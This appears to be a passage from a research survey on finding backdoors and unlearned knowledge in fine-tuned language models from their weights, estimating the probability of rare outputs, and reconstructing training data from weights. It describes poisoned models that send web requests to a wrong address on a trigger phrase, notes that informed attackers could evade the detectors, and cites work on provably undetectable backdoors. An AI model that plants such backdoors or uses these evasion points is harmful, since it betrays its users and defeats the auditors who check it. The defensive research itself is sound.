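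The method did much better than BEAT, which tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. On the five models with poisoned feedback, BEAT flagged 0.3% to 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%. Methods that look for patterns in activations need enough examples of the trigger. On one of these models, the main directions of variation in the activations separated triggered prompts from others when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. One of the directions from ΔW separated them cleanly.

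Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability or knowledge of a topic. The monitor flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in one model and 95.4% of responses to harmful requests in another. In the third, which was trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, it flagged only 36.2%. Removing the flagged directions from that model's activations raised its score on a biology test from 31% to 56%, compared with 64% before unlearning. This suggests that unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than erasing it, and that the directions affect behaviour.

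Much of this success depends on having the base model. When the pair applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, they flagged between 7% and 100% of triggered responses across the five poisoned-feedback models, even with a false positive rate of about 10%. They suspect that noise from the random initialization is the main reason. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the method could evade it.

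The monitor detects a backdoor when someone uses it, but doesn't reveal the trigger beforehand. Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three widely used open models to find out what fine-tuning had taught them. The directions they examined came from the weights, but they needed data to learn what each one does, so they ran a million chats through each model and read the ones with the most extreme similarities to these directions. Some directions concerned emoji or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In a follow-up test, Qwen, the model with the most emoji directions, used emoji in 50% of its responses to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. Zhong and Raghunathan state that this kind of audit can't find a backdoor if no chat in the sample contains its trigger.

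### Finding a backdoor before anyone uses it

In November 2026, Khilar and Bulut published methods that avoid this dependence by translating the weight change into tokens. Khilar looks for the trigger, and Bulut looks for the effect.

Khilar ranked each token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning's change to the model's early layers acts on it. This ranking is nearly useless on its own, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions of the base model whatever the task. The rankings for two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean copies of the base model and scored each token by how many standard deviations its measurement was above the clean copies' average. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

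The method's top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models. The method runs the base model once and never runs the suspect model. But it doesn't necessarily find the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its base-model value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Attackers who know the method can also defeat it.

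Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, to write code that sends web requests to the wrong address when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A script compares the weights with those of the base model and writes a page listing the 80 tokens at which the change stands out most. Most rows describe harmless changes, such as punctuation. A large language model reads the page and a brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to change, then judges whether the fine-tuning changed anything else that matters for security.

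The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Its reports on those 40 backdoored models all correctly described the wrong address. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, the language model flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on evidence from the weights. However, a simple script applying fixed rules to the same page did about as well, and neither the page nor the reports identify the trigger. The language model also missed all 12 models with a backdoor that changed a single character of the address.

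A small test on ordinary inputs detected backdoors at least as well as analysis of the weights. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on six example tasks, chosen without knowledge of the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Given this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 40 from the weights. That difference is not statistically significant, but the gap was large for backdoors in LoRA adapters, where the language model found 41 of 48 from the outputs and none from the weights. A backdoor can thus change a model's token probabilities on ordinary inputs without visibly changing its answers. In these models, training on poisoned examples had apparently made the wrong address slightly more likely even without the trigger. A more careful attacker might prevent this, but the result shows that ordinary data can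 help detect a backdoor even when the trigger is unknown.

Adapter weights can contain evidence of poisoning that Bulut's page doesn't show. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each adapter with 20 statistics from its attention matrices and trains a classifier on them. The classifier separated poisoned from harmless adapters with 100% accuracy in three families of language models. Using it doesn't require running the adapters or having their triggers, but training it requires adapters already labelled as poisoned or harmless. It also doesn't identify what a backdoor does.

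It is unclear how well any of this works on large models. Khilar cites a study in which a related classifier was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" and works best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison.

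### Most unusual structure is harmless

Skeptics of data-free search accept that a backdoor is in the weights but object that the search will return too much else. A large network responds to every meaningless string, and nearly all of these responses are accidents of interference or initialization that will never matter. The correlation of 0.78 between clean fine-tunes is a measured example. Before Khilar compared each model with clean ones, most of the search's top results were unrelated to a backdoor.

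Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in a thousand models has a backdoor, and an auditor checks 10,000 models with the detection rates that Bulut measured. The auditor would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 219 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The flags are still useful if each one takes little work to investigate, as it could with Khilar's method, where the auditor can test phrases that contain the suspicious token.

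An analyst also can't tell from the weights alone which behaviour is unwanted. A company might fine-tune a model to send requests to a new address because its servers have moved. When Bulut changed the brief to describe the redirect as intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 models, although their weights hadn't changed.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible method can detect certain backdoors, even with full access to the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to deep networks. The backdoors that Khilar and Bulut found came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, and may be much easier to detect than backdoors that an attacker has deliberately hidden in the weights.

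### Estimating the probability of a rare output

One can estimate the probability of a bad output over a broad, mathematically specified distribution of inputs, even when bad outputs are too rare to appear in a sample. This is a middle course between testing a sample of inputs and proving something about all of them.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random Python tokens ending in a colon, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They first measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs,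 so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output more common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each input x by how likely it was under the original distribution, p:

P(rare output) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if x produces the output, otherwise 0)]

Suppose only one input produces the output, and that input has probability 10⁻⁶ under p and 0.01 under q. A thousand samples from q would include it about ten times. Each occurrence is weighted by 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 0.0001, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the input's probability under p. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find a suitable q.

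The other approach records the model's final activations on n random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the output, without searching for an input that does. With 65,000 runs, this gives over four billion combinations. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

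Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the output, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. A backdoor with a password-like trigger might defeat both approaches. Gradients may not help find the password, and activations on ordinary inputs may not reveal a mechanism that only the password switches on.

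*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate them. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If each of nine steps towards the target output has a probability of one in ten given the step before, the probability of the whole sequence is one in a billion. The method generates artificial activations and gradually moves them towards the output while keeping them close to a distribution fitted to real activations. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an overestimate may be preferable when missing a danger would be much worse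 than a false alarm.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since estimated such probabilities without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with a Gaussian distribution of inputs and uses the weights to calculate, layer by layer, the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the activations. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the researchers estimated the probability that a value near the output would exceed a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,700 random samples would take, their relative error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000.

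This comes close to reading a rare behaviour from the weights alone, since the method otherwise uses only a formula for the inputs. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the method's guarantees apply only to such networks. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks will require separating learned structure from randomness, which will probably require information about how training went. They hope eventually to train networks to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that never occurs in the training data.

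Rare failures can occur on common inputs when a model's answers are sampled randomly. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When it gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74%. To estimate the probability of compliance for each request, they sampled answers from a version of the model made less safe and reweighted them, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original. This helps with failures on requests that testers can think of, but not with unknown triggers.

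For unknown triggers, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. They note that a catastrophe would then have to be defined so strictly that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident. Estimates would also have to reach extremely low probabilities. If every token is equally likely, the four tokens of "Quartz ledger:" appear at a given position with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, roughly six billion times lower than the lowest in the benchmark. A narrower distribution, such as ordinary questions that begin with a short phrase, would make the trigger more likely, but only if someone had guessed what kind of trigger to look for.

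## Can the training distribution be recovered from the weights?

Ranking a network's parts by importance requires statistics about its inputs, such as the E[x²] in w² × E[x²]. Training uses data to set the weights, so the weights might contain those statistics. If we could extract them, we could get the data distribution from the weights too, and the main objection to methods that start from the weights would be much weaker. Some traces of the data are easy to find. An unusually short token embedding suggests that the token rarely appeared in training, and comparing weights before and after fine-tuning can reveal the topics of the fine-tuning data. These traces are not enough to rank mechanisms, which requires knowing the directions in which the inputs vary and how much they vary in each.

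### Directions and variances

A network's weights may not show how much an input varied during training. Suppose a linear network learns to output x₁ + x₂, where the two inputs are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weights that start at zero, after 100 steps the weight on x₁ is about 0.1 and the weight on x₂ is almost exactly 1. At that point the weights show which input varies more. After 10,000 steps both weights are almost exactly 1, so they no longer show this.

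*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves that the weights retain some information about the training distribution in one case. If the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, the labels are chosen at random, and the initial weights favour no direction, then the principal components of the data (the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix) are also principal components of the trained first-layer weights.

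The proof uses symmetry. Suppose we reverse every input along one principal component. The distributions of inputs and initial weights stay the same. Random labels fit the reversed inputs as well as they fit the originals. Gradient descent on reversed inputs produces reversed weights, so the distribution of trained weights must also stay the same. But the reversal would change the sign of any correlation between the weights along this component and those along another, so every such correlation must be zero.

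The argument does not hold for real labels, because a reversed image may no longer match its label. Maennel and colleagues still found close alignment in the first layer of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with real labels. They attribute this to the layer processing only tiny patches of an image, which contain little information about what the whole image shows. They also pooled the first-layer filters of 70 larger networks trained with random labels. Of the ten strongest principal components of these filters, five matched a single component of the image patches and the other five matched a mixture of two.

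This recovers the axes of the data but not their order by variance. When Maennel and colleagues plotted the spread of the weights along each axis against the spread of the data, the curve usually rose and then fell. They suggest that gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance, but that directions with very high variance would dominate the output unless training held their weights down. A moderate spread in the weights along an axis could therefore mean that the data varies very little along it or a great deal. The theorem also describes an average over many training runs or an infinitely wide layer, whereas someone studying a released model usually has one finite network.

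The initial weights help, if they are available. Without weight decay, gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only within the span of the training inputs. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) use the change to estimate that span. However, the change also depends on the network's errors, so inputs that the network always handled well barely change the weights, however common they were.

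### Solving for the training examples

Model inversion means reconstructing information about the training data from a trained model. Its simplest form searches for an input that maximizes an output, which tends to produce a blurry representative of a class instead of an actual training image. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) tried this simple form on a network that had learned to classify 20 points on a circle. It found seven of the points, while their own method found all 20.

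Their method applies to networks that sort inputs into two classes. Let Φ(θ; x) be the output for input x when the weights are θ, and let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. An example's margin is yΦ, which is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. The theory assumes that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by some power of that constant, which is true of ReLU networks that have no biases after the first layer.

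The usual loss for such a classifier is log(1 + e^(−yΦ)). Once every example is on the correct side, the loss can always fall further if the weights grow. Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to roughly e^(−yΦ), so an example with a margin of 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a margin of 20, if their gradients are of similar size. Late in training, almost all of the pull comes from the examples with the smallest margin. Earlier theorems had established that, with very small steps, the weights approach a direction in which, after suitable rescaling,

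θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

Here ∇Φ lists how quickly the output changes with each weight. No λ is negative, and λ is zero for every example whose margin is above the minimum. These are the first-order conditions for achieving a given margin with the smallest possible weights.

Someone who has the network knows θ and can compute ∇Φ for any x, so the unknowns are the training examples and their λs. There is one equation per weight. One of the networks in the experiments has about 4.1 million weights, while its 500 training images contain about 1.5 million colour values. Haim and colleagues start with 1,000 random candidate images, assign half to each class, and adjust the images and the λs to make the two sides of the equations as close as possible.

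They tested this on two networks, each trained on 500 images. One separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, and the other separated odd from even digits in MNIST. They recovered dozens of recognizable but slightly noisy training images, and show the best 45 for each network. Looking at the first-layer weights alone would not have revealed them, since at most three or four of the 1,000 weight vectors looked like a training image.

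The conditions favoured reconstruction. The researchers trained on all 500 images at every step for a million steps, until the loss was below 0.000001. They started the first layer with very small weights, which made the reconstructions much better. Larger training sets made the reconstructions worse. The researchers also ran the search 100 times per network and chose the best results by comparing them with the real training images, which someone without those images couldn't do.

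Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes, to other losses and to training with weight decay. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes another extension, which uses the weights from both the start and the end of training. But according to *ImpMIA* (2025), all attacks based on these margin conditions still work only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly with simple networks.

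The margin conditions also depend on the optimizer. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states them for other measures of weight size. If size is measured by the largest absolute weight, the sum of gradients no longer equals θ. Its entries are zero for all weights smaller in absolute value than the largest, and the condition fixes only the signs and total magnitude of the remaining entries. An attack built for plain gradient descent would then solve the wrong equations.

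### Many datasets fit the same weights

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the same conditions. In a network with one layer of ReLUs, neuron j contributes vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). When its gate is open, the gradient is vⱼx for the weights wⱼ, vⱼ for the bias and wⱼ·x + bⱼ for vⱼ. All of these are linear in x, apart from a constant. So if two training examples belong to the same class, open the same gates and each have a λ of 1, we can replace them with a single example halfway between them, with a λ of 2, without changing the weighted sum of gradients.

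We can also do the reverse and split an example x into x + u and x − u, as long as this doesn't switch any gate or change the class. If some direction is orthogonal to every training example, u can be arbitrarily long in that direction. By the equation for θ, each wⱼ is a sum of training examples, so it is also orthogonal to that direction, and moving along it never affects a gate. The false examples can therefore be arbitrarily far from the real ones while having the same margin.

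This ambiguity also appears in practice. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search at different distances. Every run satisfied the conditions about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. When they shifted every pixel value in CIFAR-10 images by 5 before training and didn't account for the shift in the search, the search failed completely. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several.

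A successful search therefore depends on some knowledge of the data. Haim and colleagues used little more than the range of possible pixel values, which anyone studying an image classifier would probably know. This dependence limits the claim that weights alone determine the data, but it doesn't protect a company that trains on private photographs.

Tansley and colleagues prove stronger guarantees for a simpler kind of network, in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer is trained. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability every training example has a reconstruction closer to it than any other training example is. The required width depends on the number of input dimensions, or only on the number the data uses if those dimensions are known. The theorem assumes that the search finds the best possible solution, that all inputs have the same known length, and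 that the activation function is bounded. The last assumption excludes ReLUs, so the merging argument above doesn't apply.

### Finding text that would have produced the same change

Text is harder to recover this way because it consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method, SELECT, that selects existing text instead of generating it. SELECT needs a fine-tuned model, the base model it came from and a large pool of candidate text. It searches the pool for a set of documents whose combined gradients align with the difference between the two models' weights.

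Choosing the documents that individually match best gives many near-copies of the same document, so SELECT adds documents to the set gradually and scores each one by its effect on the total. It uses only the last layer's gradients to save computation, and it runs the fine-tuned model to label the documents.

In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples of a classification task. SELECT then picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the original data. The researchers trained a new model on these passages and measured its accuracy on the original task.

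| Original task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The difference in weights contains useful information about the task, but the selected passages did not resemble the original data much more than random ones did. On the news task, the measured distance between the two collections of text fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, whereas using real training examples instead of the selected text brought it down to about 0.69. With Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to predict ordinary text, the selected documents lowered perplexity from 3.31 to 2.30, close to the 2.01 that the original data gave, but the distance barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. The researchers suggest that the pool already resembled the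 original data. Even so, text can work well as a substitute for the original training data without being a good estimate of what that data was.

The pool also limits what SELECT can find. When Morris and colleagues used film reviews as the pool for the encyclopedia task, accuracy was 11.3%, not far above the 7% expected from guessing among 14 classes.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (February 2026) reported better results on a related problem, deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. It uses reinforcement learning to detect and reconstruct training text, and concludes that weights encode more about the data than earlier methods had revealed. To rank mechanisms, though, we would also need to know how common each kind of text was.

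### Estimating proportions

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to estimate these proportions directly in *WARP*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT, an older language model from Google, on sets of 5,000 texts drawn from several categories in known proportions. Like SELECT, their method compares the gradients of sample texts with the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. It averages the results for each category, and a small network converts the averages into estimated proportions.

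The average error per category was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for assuming all categories were equally common. The GPT-2 estimates are still rough, off by about 12 percentage points on a task with four news topics, whose shares average 25%.

The method also needs a lot of outside information. Huang and colleagues used 2,500 labelled texts from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and they trained the small network on 32 other models with known proportions. Without that network, the error for BERT was 0.086, worse than the 0.063 from a simpler method that measures how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on each sample text.

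One can also train a network to predict the proportions from another network's weights. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) does this for a collection of small transformers, with 25% lower error (measured as KL divergence) than earlier networks of this kind. This kind of network is also trained on models whose training data is known.

General-purpose language models often guess the training data instead. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received the middle layers of three small language models, trained on Python code, English and Japanese written in Latin letters. It answered "English" in all 15 runs. Yet in every run, its list of attention heads that copy earlier text included the one Kundu had measured. Takehi and colleagues had reported that GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts in a similar test, so the failure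 to identify the training data may be specific to Claude or to these networks.

A language model can name the correct training dataset by guessing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* includes a control in which the author scrambled the values within each weight array of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The scrambled network performed no better than chance, but Claude still named CIFAR-10 as its best guess, though its confidence was 45%, compared with 90% for the unscrambled network.

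### Could recovered data replace real data?

The studies above measure how well recovered data matches the original or trains a new model, not whether it can be used to rank a network's parts correctly. There is reason to doubt that it can, because the margin equation involves only the examples nearest the boundary between classes, and these can be quite unlike the rest.

Suppose a linear classifier computes ½x₁ + ½x₂. One class in its training data has a few examples at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and far more at (1, 9), and the other class has the negatives of these points. The first two kinds have a margin of 1 and the third has a margin of 5, so only the first two affect the final weights. If those two kinds are equally common, deleting either weight changes the output on them by the same amount in mean square. On the full data, however, deleting the weight on x₂ changes the output by about 81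 times as much in mean square as deleting the weight on x₁.

The equation doesn't contain frequencies either. Copying one training example a thousand times doesn't change the requirement that the network classify it with a margin of at least 1. The copies can affect the route that training takes, but the λs don't reflect how many there are. *WARP* shows that some frequency information survives ordinary fine-tuning, which stops long before this limit, but only as rough shares of categories listed in advance. Fisher information and activation covariance depend on much finer detail.

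A bias towards unusual examples could help someone looking for rare mechanisms. If an attacker planted a backdoor with a few poisoned images that ended up on the margin, a reconstruction might include one of them, with its trigger, while a random sample of the training data would probably miss them. This is speculative, since reconstruction attacks work only on small networks and the poisoned images might not be on the margin.

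For language models, a simpler option is to run the model and collect the text it writes. A model trained only to predict text should produce common kinds of text often and rare kinds seldom, so its samples provide information about frequency that the margin conditions do not. This method needs no dataset, but it requires running the model, not just reading its weights. The samples would also reflect the model's errors and would rarely if ever contain a secret trigger phrase. A model fine-tuned as a chatbot mostly writes answers, so its samples may not resemble its inputs, which are largely users' questions.

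Even a perfect copy of the training data might give the wrong ranking of which parts matter most when a network is in use. Haim and colleagues balanced their two classes, as developers often do, so half of their CIFAR-10 training images showed animals. If someone used that network on a traffic camera, which the weights wouldn't record, nearly all of its inputs would show vehicles, and the parts that distinguish animals would matter much less than they do on the training data.
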